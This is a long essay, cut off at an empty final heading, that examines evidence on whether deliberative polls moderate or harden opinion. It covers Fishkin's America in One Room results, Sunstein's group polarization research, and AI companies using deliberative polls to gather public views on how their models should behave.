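# Does deliberative polling moderate or harden public opinion, and can it supply stable value judgements for AI?

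## What a deliberative poll is and what it is meant to reveal

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people on a public issue, bring them together for a few days to discuss it with balanced information and opposing experts, and then ask them the same questions again. The answers are confidential, and nobody asks participants to reach a consensus. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, proposed the idea in an *Atlantic Monthly* article in 1988. The first such poll took place in Britain in 1994, according to Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* About 300 people discussed crime, and by Fishkin's account in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'*, they stayed tough on crime but came to see the limits of prison. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, there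 have now been more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

Researchers disagree about how the discussion affects opinion. Some think it moves people away from extreme positions, others that it pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, and others that it shifts opinion in no consistent direction. The disagreement now matters outside political science because AI companies have begun using deliberative polls to find out how people want AI systems to behave.

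### The trouble with ordinary polls

George Gallup, the pioneer of opinion polling, called the new technique a "sampling referendum" and hoped it would give a whole nation something like the New England town meeting, where citizens heard the arguments and then registered a view. A random sample does give every citizen the same chance of being heard. But Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that the typical respondent has barely thought about the question before the interviewer raises it and knows little that bears on it. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse called answers given with so little thought and knowledge "nonattitudes". Fishkin and Luskin suspect that "minimal attitudes" is often more accurate.

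Some people will give pollsters an opinion on a law that does not exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about a fictional Public Affairs Act of 1975 and other invented or unknown legislation, and 20 to 40 percent offered an opinion. In one experiment, the share fell from 24 to 4 percent when respondents could say they hadn't thought much about the issue. HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated the exercise online during Barack Obama's presidency, with an "unsure" option, and 15 percent still took a side on repealing the act. Adding a party cue had a much larger effect. When the question said Obama supported repeal, 39 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats disagreed with repeal. When it said Republicans in Congress supported repeal, 28 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans disagreed.

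*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that 15 percent of respondents in Britain took a position on a non-existent Monetary Control Bill and 11 percent on a non-existent Agricultural Trade Bill. These respondents seem to have worked out what such a bill might be about and answered from their existing loyalties rather than at random. This is worse for pollsters than pure guessing, because evenly split random answers would tend to cancel out in a large sample, whereas answers that follow the wording or the party label push the total one way. Still, most respondents in all these studies declined to invent a view, and the studies don't show how many answers about real policies have as little basis.

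*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains why people know so little about matters that affect them by pointing to what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. One opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything, so it makes sense for people with jobs and families to spend their time on other things. For the same reason, they have little incentive to weigh arguments they have already heard. When they do talk about politics, they mostly talk with people like themselves.

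Fishkin proposed finding out what the public would think under good conditions, with time, decent information, and opponents to argue with, and not only what it thinks now. Political theorists had long posed such hypothetical questions as thought experiments. In a famous example, John Rawls's "original position", people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Fishkin and Luskin wanted to run an actual experiment instead. They acknowledge that the result describes a public that does not exist. It is neither a snapshot of current opinion nor a forecast.

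### The procedure, step by step

Organisers begin with a random sample of the relevant population, because only random selection gives everyone a known chance of taking part and lets statisticians put a margin of error on the result. Volunteers would over-represent people who already care. Non-attendance then weakens the sample. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood looked at 14 polls and found that roughly three quarters of the people invited did not attend. Attendance ranged from about 92 percent in one Chinese locality to 4 percent in an Argentine poll. Fishkin and Luskin report that attenders are a bit older, better educated and more knowledgeable than those who stay away, "but not by much". O'Flynn and Sood are more concerned, with some reason, since the method is meant to show what inattentive citizens would think and some of those citizens never attend.

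The first survey takes place before anyone has seen the project's materials, so it provides a baseline for measuring change. It also includes people who later decline to attend, which allows the comparison between attenders and absentees just described.

Those who accept receive briefing materials that set out the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with opposing stakes in the issue checks the materials for balance and accuracy, so that no side can steer the result by choosing the facts. Participants usually have several weeks before the event to read and to talk with family and friends. This preparation is one-sided. At a deliberative poll held before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, an extra survey on arrival showed that "yes" and "no" supporters had mostly learned facts that favoured their own position. Over the weekend, each side learned more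 of the facts it had been avoiding.

At the event, organisers randomly assign people to small groups, typically of about a dozen, which mixes them in a way that everyday conversation doesn't. Trained moderators try to keep the discussion civil, encourage quiet participants to speak, keep talkative ones from dominating, and make sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing document. They don't fully succeed. In two online polls where researchers had records of speaking time, many participants hardly spoke.

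Each group also agrees on questions to put to panels of experts and policymakers in a plenary session. The questions usually concern consequences, costs and trade-offs, on which experts differ, so the panel has to include opposing views. Participants are asked to agree only on the questions, and groups tend to choose a question because their members disagree about the answer.

At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again in private, which Fishkin and Luskin liken to a secret ballot. Participants can record an unpopular view they have come to hold, or disagreement they hid during the discussion, without facing the group.

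Many deliberative polls add a control group of comparable people who answer the same surveys at the same times without deliberating. The 2019 poll America in One Room, for example, had 526 participants and 844 controls. If a scandal breaks or prices jump between the two surveys, both groups experience it, so any change among the deliberators beyond that in the control group is more plausibly due to the deliberative event. The comparison is less reliable than in a drug trial because the controls are usually a separate random sample, whereas the deliberators are only those members of their own sample who chose to attend.

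Using a control group also shows only the combined effect of a deliberative poll, not how much comes from the briefing, the moderators, the mixed groups or the weeks of anticipation. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments that separated information from discussion and found little or no opinion change among people who only received information. This is their main reason for bringing people together. But Fishkin and Luskin list the moderators, the diversity of the groups and the confidentiality of the final survey among the elements whose separate effects they did not know.

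### A poll and not a verdict

Deliberative polls belong to a family of "minipublics", small and roughly representative groups of citizens who meet to deliberate. Most other minipublics end in a joint recommendation. A citizens' jury has up to two dozen members who try to reach consensus. Citizens' assemblies are often larger and meet for longer. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform had about 160 members and met over successive weekends. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

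An assembly gives officials a text that its members have endorsed, whereas a deliberative poll produces a distribution of individual answers on each proposal and leaves others to decide what to do with the results. The poll's designers don't ask participants to agree, because that would put pressure on dissenters and the designers want to know what each person concluded. Any convergence will still be visible in the questionnaires.

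### What the second survey measures

A considered judgement is the answer a person gives after weighing information and opposing arguments. The Stanford lab writes that the changes in a deliberative poll "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with better information and more engagement. This claims somewhat more than the procedure can show, because the second survey records the considered judgements of the people who came, after one weekend with one set of briefing materials.

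The idea of a considered judgement rests on a more demanding one, the full-consideration attitude. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, defines this as the attitude a person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection, and takes it as an axiom that this attitude best fits the person's own values and interests. No one can observe it, because no one can provide unlimited information or has unlimited time to think. A longer event with more detailed briefing books would yield only another considered judgement, perhaps a better one. Luskin and colleagues reply that they need only suppose the attitude exists, not observe it, because without some such reference point the claim that discussion "distorts" opinion has no meaning.

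On a scale from 0 to 1, they measure how appropriate an attitude is for its holder as one minus its distance from the holder's full-consideration attitude. Suppose someone starts at 0.6 and ends the weekend at 0.8. If that person's full-consideration attitude is 0.9, appropriateness has risen from 0.7 to 0.9. If it is 0.3, appropriateness has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5. The person's two questionnaires are the same in both cases, so a move toward the extreme or the middle doesn't by itself show whether the attitude has become more appropriate.

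Indirect evidence suggests that opinion changes during deliberation tend to come from people working out what their own values imply. Fishkin and Luskin report that the participants who know most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the net change, and that values and factual beliefs predict people's policy positions better after deliberation than before. Both findings fit this explanation, but neither measures how much participants had left to work out, and better-organised opinions could also come from absorbing a well-organised briefing.

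### Four questions about change

Asking whether deliberation "moderates" opinion combines several separate questions: whether the average position moved, whether people became less extreme, whether opposing camps moved closer together, and whether people came to want more limits on what individuals, firms or technologies may do.

Suppose a town holds a deliberative poll on banning private cars from its centre, with equal numbers of Red Party and Blue Party supporters. Participants rate the ban from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The Reds' average rises from 4 before the event to 7 afterwards, and the Blues' average rises from 8 to 9.

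The overall average has risen from 6 to 8. This is hardening, because opinion moved toward the nearer end of the scale; moderation would have been movement toward the midpoint of 5. Each party's average is also further from the midpoint than it was before. The party gap, which is the distance between the two parties' averages, has halved from four points to two. Because 10 stands for a ban, the rise is also a restrictive shift, meaning a move toward favouring more limits. If 10 instead meant opening a car-free centre to traffic and the numbers were the same, opinion would still have moved and hardened and the party gap would still have halved, but the shift would be toward fewer limits.

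An overall average can also hide changes within each party. If the Reds had moved from 2 to 4 and the Blues from 8 to 6, the average would have stayed at 5, even though both parties had moderated and the gap between them had shrunk from 6 points to 2.

Researchers add to the confusion by defining polarization differently. Luskin and colleagues say a group has polarized when its average moves toward the nearer extreme, and they treat whether members became more alike as a separate question. By their definition, a discussion group with the first set of car-ban figures has polarized. Fishkin and colleagues say depolarization has occurred when parties that began on opposite sides come closer together or end up on the same side. By that definition, the same group has depolarized, and it would have done so even if the gap between the parties had grown, as long as both ended up in favour.

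### Why AI developers became interested

A company that releases an AI model has to choose its default behaviour, for instance on contested political questions, and that choice affects everyone who uses the model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) assumes that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) says the field had come to agree that public input was needed, but lacked a well-defined process for gathering it and training models on it. Simply collecting preferences has the same weakness as an ordinary poll. OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank alternative responses from its models, and later acknowledged that they had judged the responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would need more time for deliberation. Deliberative polling gives participants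 that time. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a project with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online in November 2025 about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says the company took part because agents will soon handle more transactions and tasks for users, and companies need ways to learn what people expect of them.

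## The case that deliberation moderates opinion

Fishkin thinks discussion brings opposing camps closer together if they start far apart and the organisers design it well. He makes this argument most fully with Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn in their study of America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters. Fishkin and colleagues start from the premise that partisans hold one-sided views because they have mostly heard one side. Partisans talk mostly among themselves, choose news that suits their views, and get more of the same from social media algorithms. Many have never taken the other party's arguments seriously, and some may never have heard them.

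### Why discussion might bring partisans closer

The prediction that balanced briefing materials will moderate opinion depends on which arguments people have already heard. Balance alone gives no reason to expect moderation, because equally good arguments on each side could cancel out and leave average opinion where it was. But suppose a voter has heard nine arguments for admitting fewer refugees and one for admitting more. A weekend that covers ten arguments on each side will give her one new argument for her position and nine against it, so she should move toward the middle. A voter with the opposite history should also move toward the middle.

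New arguments only help if people listen to them, and partisans often don't. In 1990, the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished between "directional" reasoning, in which people work toward a conclusion they want, and reasoning that aims at accuracy. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge later found directional reasoning among partisans, who argued against evidence they disliked and accepted evidence they liked without questioning it. If participants in a deliberative poll did the same, hearing from opponents could make both sides more extreme.

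Kunda concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements or be evaluated by others, or when their judgements will become public or affect someone's life. A deliberative poll creates some of these conditions, because participants have to give their reasons to people who disagree with them. In the 2019 poll they could also send factual questions to neutral fact checkers, who replied during the event. People also have more reason to inform themselves when they are one voice in a dozen than when they are one in millions.

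Because the final survey is confidential, participants don't expect their judgements to become public, which gives them less reason to be accurate. But confidentiality also reduces the pressure to go along with the group, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers one of the forces that drive groups to extremes. Having to give reasons is plausibly enough to make people care about accuracy, but this motive is inferred from the design of the event and the opinion changes that followed, not measured directly.

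Deliberation may also improve how partisans feel about each other. According to the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport developed in the 1950s, contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice under four conditions: the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of an institution. Later meta-analyses found that contact works best when all four are present, though none is essential. At a deliberative poll, the moderators tell everyone that their opinion counts equally, the group works together to agree on questions for the experts, and the organisers (and usually some journalists) treat the event as important.

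Earlier polls gave some reason for optimism. Attitudes toward policies affecting the Roma in Bulgaria and Aboriginal people in Australia changed after deliberative polls, and researchers used the contact hypothesis to explain the changes. In Northern Ireland, a deliberative poll led Protestants and Catholics to see each other's community as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

Fishkin and colleagues predict that deliberation will moderate opinion where the parties begin far apart, though not in every case, because one-sided argument is most likely to have shaped people's views there. They are less sure what to expect from people at the very ends of the scale, who might be the most fixed in their views, or might have had the least serious contact with the other side and so have the most to learn from it.

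### America in One Room

The event took place in Dallas on September 19–22, 2019, shortly before the Democratic presidential primaries. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the 526 deliberators and 844 controls from the registered voters in its national panel. All but three deliberators completed the final survey. Participants stayed in the same small group of about 13 all weekend and alternated between 90-minute group discussions and 90-minute expert sessions.

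They rated 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Many proposals came from presidential candidates, but the briefing materials left out the candidates' names and parties. This was a sensible precaution, because a party label strongly affected people's answers about the fictional Public Affairs Act.

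Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the 47 proposals as cases of extreme partisan polarization, using two criteria. First, at least 15 percent of Democrats had to choose the most extreme answer at one end of the scale, and at least 15 percent of Republicans had to choose the most extreme answer at the other. Second, most members of each party who took a position had to be on the same side as their party's most extreme respondents, which ensured that those respondents weren't a fringe within their party.

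Fishkin and colleagues report that the parties' average positions were closer after the weekend on 22 of the 26 proposals, and significantly closer on 19. The averages they print show a smaller gap on 23 proposals and a slightly larger one on the other three, which were a Green New Deal, more oil and gas production, and taxing capital gains like wages. The 19 include one exception, rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. The gap on that proposal did not shrink significantly, but Republicans moved from opposing it to supporting it, so both parties ended up on the same side.

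Opinion in the control group hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues reported significant convergence on 20 of the 26 proposals when they compared the deliberators with the controls. News events or simply repeating the questionnaire are therefore unlikely to explain most of the convergence.

Three proposals show how the gap closed. The figures are average ratings from Fishkin and colleagues.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
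|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn ("baby bonds") | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

Republicans moved 2.33 points on refugees, from clearly supporting a cut in numbers to slightly opposing it. The share of Republicans in favour fell from 65 to 34 percent. Democrats already opposed the cut and moved a further 0.91 points against it. Because Republicans moved further, the gap between the parties shrank even though Democratic opinion hardened.

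The minimum wage proposal lost support in both parties, and Democrats moved more than Republicans. Democrats worried about setting one national wage for places with very different economies, and the share of them in favour fell from 82 to 59 percent. Republicans were against the increase from the start and hardened their position, with opposition rising from 63 to 71 percent.

Baby bonds had been a centrepiece of Senator Cory Booker's presidential campaign. Democratic support fell from 62 to 21 percent and Republican support from 15 to 5 percent. With the two parties weighted equally, the average rating dropped from 4.75 to 2.43, toward the nearer end of the scale. Luskin and colleagues would call this polarization, but Fishkin and colleagues consider it one of the most dramatic cases of depolarization in the study.

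These three proposals fit a wider pattern. On at least seven of the 26 proposals, one party moved significantly toward its own end of the scale while the gap between the parties narrowed. Democrats did so in six of those cases, for instance becoming more supportive of visas for low-skilled workers and more opposed to a corporate tax cut. The parties did not both make statistically significant moves toward each other on any of the 26. Either one party did nearly all the moving, or both moved in the same direction and one moved further.

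This doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the argument, in which each party arrives knowing its own half of the arguments and moves toward the middle after learning the other half. Fishkin and colleagues allow for movement by one party alone, and they could reply that on any given issue one party had examined its view less carefully. Some of the reasons participants gave support this. According to Fishkin's later book, which Bzdek summarises, many Republicans in Dallas worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes. They learned that these immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country then fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democrats learned what baby bonds would cost.

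The materials, the experts or the tone of the discussion may have favoured particular conclusions. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that opinion on immigration became markedly more sympathetic, despite their efforts to provide a balance of views. But a consistent political slant would not easily explain the overall results, since several progressive spending proposals lost support in the same weekend. More than 90 percent of participants in each party also strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Bias on individual issues remains possible, and participants might not have noticed it.

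People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved inward, on average, on all 26 proposals. This was almost inevitable, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inward, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones next time. But even compared with the controls, the two extreme groups converged significantly on every proposal.

The size of these moves varied widely. Republicans who had been completely against the Trans-Pacific Partnership ended at an average of 5.05, just past the midpoint, while those who had been completely against baby bonds ended at 0.39. On repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, the share of Republicans most strongly in favor fell from 48 to 22 percent, while the share of Democrats most strongly opposed fell only from 58 to 50 percent.

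### Feelings toward the other party

Disagreement about policy and mutual dislike don't always go together. Setälä and O'Flynn (2024), in *Can Deliberative Democracy Provide Remedies for Affective Polarisation?*, define affective polarization as warm feelings toward one's own group and negative feelings toward another. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

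The Dallas participants arrived with very cold feelings toward the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose 13 points, from 19.5 degrees before the event to 32.6 after it, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose 14 points, from 20.2 to 34.6. Among the controls, both ratings fell by less than one point. Participants' ratings of their own party barely changed, so the gap between their ratings of the two parties narrowed by 11 points for Democrats and 16 for Republicans.

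These effects are large for a single weekend and, as Fishkin and colleagues note, large compared with those of other experiments that try to reduce partisan dislike. But participants moved only from strong dislike to milder dislike, and each party still rated the other well below the middle of the thermometer.

People with the most extreme opinions warmed most toward the other party. Democrats who had given no extreme answers on the 26 polarized proposals warmed toward Republicans by only 3 points, while those who had given 16 or more warmed by 16 points, from 8 to 24. The corresponding rises among Republicans were 10 and 24 points. Fishkin and colleagues speculate that people with extreme views had been the most isolated from the other party, so meeting its members changed their impressions most.

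The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall warming. The breakdown covers only the deliberators, and someone who starts at 5 degrees has much more room to rise than fall. Some of the groups were also tiny, such as the ten Republicans behind the 24-point rise.

Setälä and O'Flynn point out that hostility between parties probably makes people less willing to deliberate with the other side. The most hostile partisans may therefore have declined the invitation to Dallas, in which case the thermometer readings show only how contact affects people who are willing to accept it. Setälä and O'Flynn still think realists are too quick to conclude from everyday partisanship that citizens can't deliberate. Election campaigns, especially negative ones, intensify partisan hostility, so people who reason badly during a campaign may reason better in a setting with different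 incentives.

### Where the parties didn't converge

In Dallas, the parties moved significantly closer on about half of all 47 proposals, but on only five of the 21 that did not meet the criteria for extreme polarization. This difference fits the prediction by Fishkin and colleagues that only the highly polarized issues would show moderation, but we would expect it anyway, because a small gap can't shrink by much. Either way, the study gives little support to the broader claim that deliberation brings people together on whatever they discuss.

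The results also come from a survey that participants filled in at the end of the weekend, just before going home. Some of the effects faded in later follow-up surveys.

### Later polls in the series

Stanford and Helena, which sponsored the Dallas event, have since held several more polls under the same name. After the second of them, Michael Dennis of NORC said that each had moved toward convergence, according to Euronews' *Can talking about climate change help us to agree on solutions?* (2021). The published figures are more uneven.

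The second poll, on climate and energy, took place in September 2021. A sample of 962 people deliberated by video (Persuasion, *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?*), and an AI system moderated the discussions, according to Helena's *America in One Room*. The share of Republicans who agreed that human activity causes rising temperatures increased from 35 to 54 percent, while the share of Democrats edged up to 94 percent (Tyson and Mendonca, 2021). The gap narrowed substantially on this question of fact, though Democrats had almost no room to move further up.

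As in Dallas, which group moved depended on the question. Euronews reports that Texans moved toward Californians on reaching net zero emissions, and Californians moved toward Texans on building new nuclear plants. *Together For Our Planet* (2021), from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), describes the shifts as generally in the same direction across party lines. NORC's *America in One Room* calls the result "a similar convergence of opinions" and cites the 70 percent of participants who said they were willing to use less electricity, but that combined figure can't show whether the parties got closer.

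In the next national poll, in 2023, 582 registered voters discussed democratic reform online. Stanford reports many significant changes toward agreement between the parties. In July 2024, 430 first-time voters aged 17 and 18 met in Washington. Stanford CDDRL's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data on First-Time Voters' Political Attitudes* (2024) reports that their support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions who are not in prison rose from 61 to 80 percent, and among Republicans from 48 to 65 percent. In *First-time presidential voters met to discuss politics and democracy*, Elobaid (2024) adds that participants felt more respect for people they strongly disagreed with.

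Most of the 2024 figures are for the whole sample, so they show more about the direction of opinion than about the party gap. Opinion often moved the same way as it had in Dallas five years earlier. For example, in 2024 support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 62 to 48 percent and support for free public college tuition from 66 to 56 percent, while opposition to repealing the Affordable Care Act rose from 52 to 72 percent. This makes it less likely that the Dallas results were a fluke of one sample, although Stanford's lab was involved in both events and may have framed the arguments similarly.

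A successor event brought 400 first-time voters to Washington in July 2026 to discuss AI, immigration and foreign policy, among other topics. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes participants who began to question their stereotypes of people with other political beliefs. Its account relies on participants' own reflections and does not include measurements of their policy views before and after the event.

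The best later test of whether parties converge comes from Pennsylvania, where 175 registered voters deliberated in June 2025 and 502 others served as controls. Fishkin said in Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* that participants "consistently depolarized" on issues that cable news treats as hopeless partisan battles. Participants' attitudes toward opponents improved. The share who said they respected the point of view of people who strongly disagreed with them rose from 72 to 91 percent, and the share who thought such people had good reasons, but that the side opposing them had better ones, rose from 30 to 45 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) cautioned that the setting was very controlled, unlike what most voters encounter.

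Deliberation did not consistently bring the parties closer on policy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Executive Summary* (2025) gives exact before-and-after support in both parties for 13 proposals. The gap between the parties narrowed on seven of them and widened on six. It narrowed on early in-person voting, where Republican support rose from 43 to 57 percent and Democratic support from 80 to 86 percent. Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 42 to 72 percent among Republicans and from 30 to 69 percent among Democrats, which reduced the gap from 12 points to 3. But on state grants for rural hospitals to hire staff, Republican support fell from 83 to 72 percent while Democratic support rose from 89 to 97 percent, which widened the gap from 6 points to 25.

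Some of these changes will be noise, since a sample of 175 contains few members of each party. Many of the 13 proposals also didn't divide the parties much at the start, so Fishkin and colleagues' theory makes no prediction about them. Only two started with majority support in one party and minority support in the other, which is roughly the situation the theory is about. One was early voting, where the gap narrowed, and the other was baby bonds.

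In Dallas, the partisan gap in support for baby bonds had fallen from 47 percentage points to 16. In Pennsylvania, it grew from 25 to 32, as support fell from 57 to 50 percent among Democrats and from 32 to 18 percent among Republicans. Both parties became less favourable in both polls, but Democrats, who had started out more supportive, moved more in Dallas, while Republicans moved more in Pennsylvania. Visas for low-skilled workers became more popular with both parties in both polls, but the partisan gap narrowed in Dallas and widened in Pennsylvania. On these two proposals, the direction in which deliberation moved opinion was more consistent than its effect on the gap between the parties.

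## The case that deliberation hardens opinion

Cass Sunstein expects discussion to do roughly the opposite of what Fishkin predicts. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) argues that people who deliberate together tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Opponents of the minimum wage who discuss it with each other are likely to become more opposed, and people who think global warming is a serious problem are likely to end up insisting on severe measures. In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (2019) repeats the claim in the same general form and calls the answer "now clear".

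Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, notes that the experiments don't compare opinions with any outside standard, so a group that moves from mild to strong support for a sensible policy also counts as polarized. Sunstein worries most about separate groups moving in opposite directions, with each hearing mainly its own side, and thinks this process helps explain feuds, ethnic antagonism and radicalization.

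### Where the "law" came from

Psychologists first noticed the effect while studying risk. *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization* (Turner, 2021) describes a questionnaire James Stoner used in 1961, which asked how much risk would be acceptable in various life decisions, such as choosing a research project with a high payoff over a safer one. People tended to accept more risk after discussing these choices in a group, and for several years researchers thought the effect applied only to risk. But in 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that Parisian school students' opinions of President Charles de Gaulle and of American foreign policy also became more extreme after discussion.

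*Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of such experiments in the hundreds. Depending on the topic, groups have moved toward more caution, more hostility to outsiders, more lenient punishments or more extreme political attitudes. Discussion seems to amplify whatever tendency the group started with, and the shifts toward caution show that it doesn't simply make people reckless.

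In most of these studies, researchers ask people for their opinions, put them in groups of about two to six who mostly lean the same way, let them talk, and ask again. In many, they also tell the group to reach a consensus, which a deliberative poll never does. The effect is less regular than the word "law" suggests. The social psychologist Roger Brown, whom Turner quotes, used the experiment as a class exercise for years and said it worked beautifully, but he warned students that the shift was not large and didn't happen in every group.

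### Why a like-minded group might go further

Sunstein relies on two explanations from this research, one about the arguments people hear and the other about how they want to look to the rest of the group.

Suppose five neighbours rate a proposed wind farm from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and their ratings are 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, an average of 7. They all know the same argument against it, that turbines spoil the view. Each also knows three arguments in favour, but these only partly overlap, so there are eight in total. When the neighbours meet and share all their arguments, each hears five new ones in favour and none against. If each new argument raises a listener's rating by a fifth of a point, every rating rises by one point and the average goes from 7 to 8.

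None of the neighbours reasoned badly. Each heard new arguments and gave them some weight. But the people who could have supplied the missing arguments weren't there, and the neighbours had no way of knowing how lopsided their sample was.

Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache set up something close to this in an experiment published in 2013, which Turner describes. They divided participants into two camps and gave each person a few arguments from a fixed list of twelve, six for each side. Everyone in a camp had the same argument for the other side, so almost anything new they heard from a fellow member supported their own side. For three rounds, participants talked only within their camps, and both camps became more extreme. When the camps then began talking to each other, they moved toward consensus. Sunstein's and Fishkin's theories would each predict both results.

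The other explanation is social comparison. Suppose the same neighbours exchange no arguments and only learn each other's ratings. The two who gave a 6 had thought of themselves as keen supporters, but find that they are the least keen in the group, so they move up to 7. The two at 8 already support the idea more strongly than most of the group, which the group admires, so they feel no need to come down. The ratings are now 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the average has risen to 7.4.

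This only works because people would rather be ahead of the group than behind it. If they merely wanted to fit in, they would all meet at 7, and the average wouldn't change. Solomon Asch's experiments, which Sunstein cites, show that the desire to fit in is strong, but that desire would explain only why a group converges, not why it converges on a more extreme position. Participants had to pick the line that matched another in length, a task so easy that they normally erred less than 1 percent of the time. When the other people in the room, who were working with Asch, all gave the same wrong answer, participants erred 36.8 percent of the time.

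The two processes can also reinforce each other. Once a group starts to agree, members become reluctant to mention facts that count against the emerging view, so the arguments become even more one-sided. Sunstein adds that people who dislike a group's direction may leave, which makes the remaining group more extreme on average even if none of its members has changed their mind.

Two studies in Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, suggest that part of the hardening also comes from people repeatedly stating their own opinions. In Turner's computer model, opinions harden because people with extreme opinions are more stubborn than moderates, so the moderates change their opinions more.

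Gabbay and colleagues think that whether deliberation hardens opinion depends on who forms the majority. Suppose three people want to wager 1, 2 and 3 units on the same outcome. If the people at 2 and 3 accept each other's reasoning more easily than the person at 2 accepts the reasoning of the person at 1, they will settle on 2.5 and the person at 1 will go along with them. The group's wager is then higher than its original average of 2. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) reports their betting experiment, in which groups backing the favourite hardened, while the effect was absent or much weaker in groups backing the underdog. Both kinds of group were like-minded, so agreement among members isn't enough by itself to harden opinion.

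The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A balanced briefing should help if people hear too few opposing arguments, and a confidential questionnaire should help if they are trying to impress each other. Neither would help much if people strengthen their opinions by repeating them.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports the best-known political test, held in Colorado with 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They rated their agreement with a position on each issue on a ten-point scale before and after the discussion.

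The people from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues and the people from Colorado Springs became more conservative, so their views ended up further apart. Members of the same group also came to agree with each other more. Their private, anonymous answers hardened too, not just what they said in front of the group.

That last result is the most awkward for deliberative polling, which relies on a confidential final questionnaire to counter group pressure. Sunstein distinguishes a shift in a group's joint decision from a shift in what its members say when polled anonymously afterwards, and notes that researchers often treat the two as the same. The Colorado participants seem to have changed their own opinions as well as their groups' joint positions. If only the joint positions had become more extreme, confidentiality would have been a good defence.

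Turner's more basic objection is that the hardening might not be real. On a scale with a fixed top, people with very strong opinions and people with extremely strong opinions have to tick the same box. Turner's example is the French students' opinions of de Gaulle, given on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rose from about 0.9 before discussion to 1.2 afterwards. Turner showed that an unchanged underlying average of 1.2 could produce both figures. If opinions were widely spread at first, many students would have felt more strongly than +3 could express, and recording those opinions as +3 would have pulled the average down to 0.9. As the students converged, fewer opinions would have exceeded the scale, and the recorded average would have risen to 1.2.

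Turner re-examined ten influential studies and concluded that, in the worst case, simple convergence could explain about nine in ten of their reported shifts, including five of the six in Colorado (three issues in two cities). The published averages are therefore compatible with no hardening, but Turner couldn't check whether any occurred because the original data weren't available. The explanation also requires opinions to start out widely spread, which is a little strange in groups that researchers put together because their members agreed.

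Still, the Colorado results are vulnerable to this explanation. Members came to agree with each other more, as it requires, and cutting off strong opinions at both ends of the scale would make two cities on opposite sides appear to move apart. Two older sets of experiments, on racial attitudes and gender roles, held up somewhat better, possibly because they used 18-point scales. Turner expects better-designed studies to find hardening in some settings.

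### Juries and punitive damages

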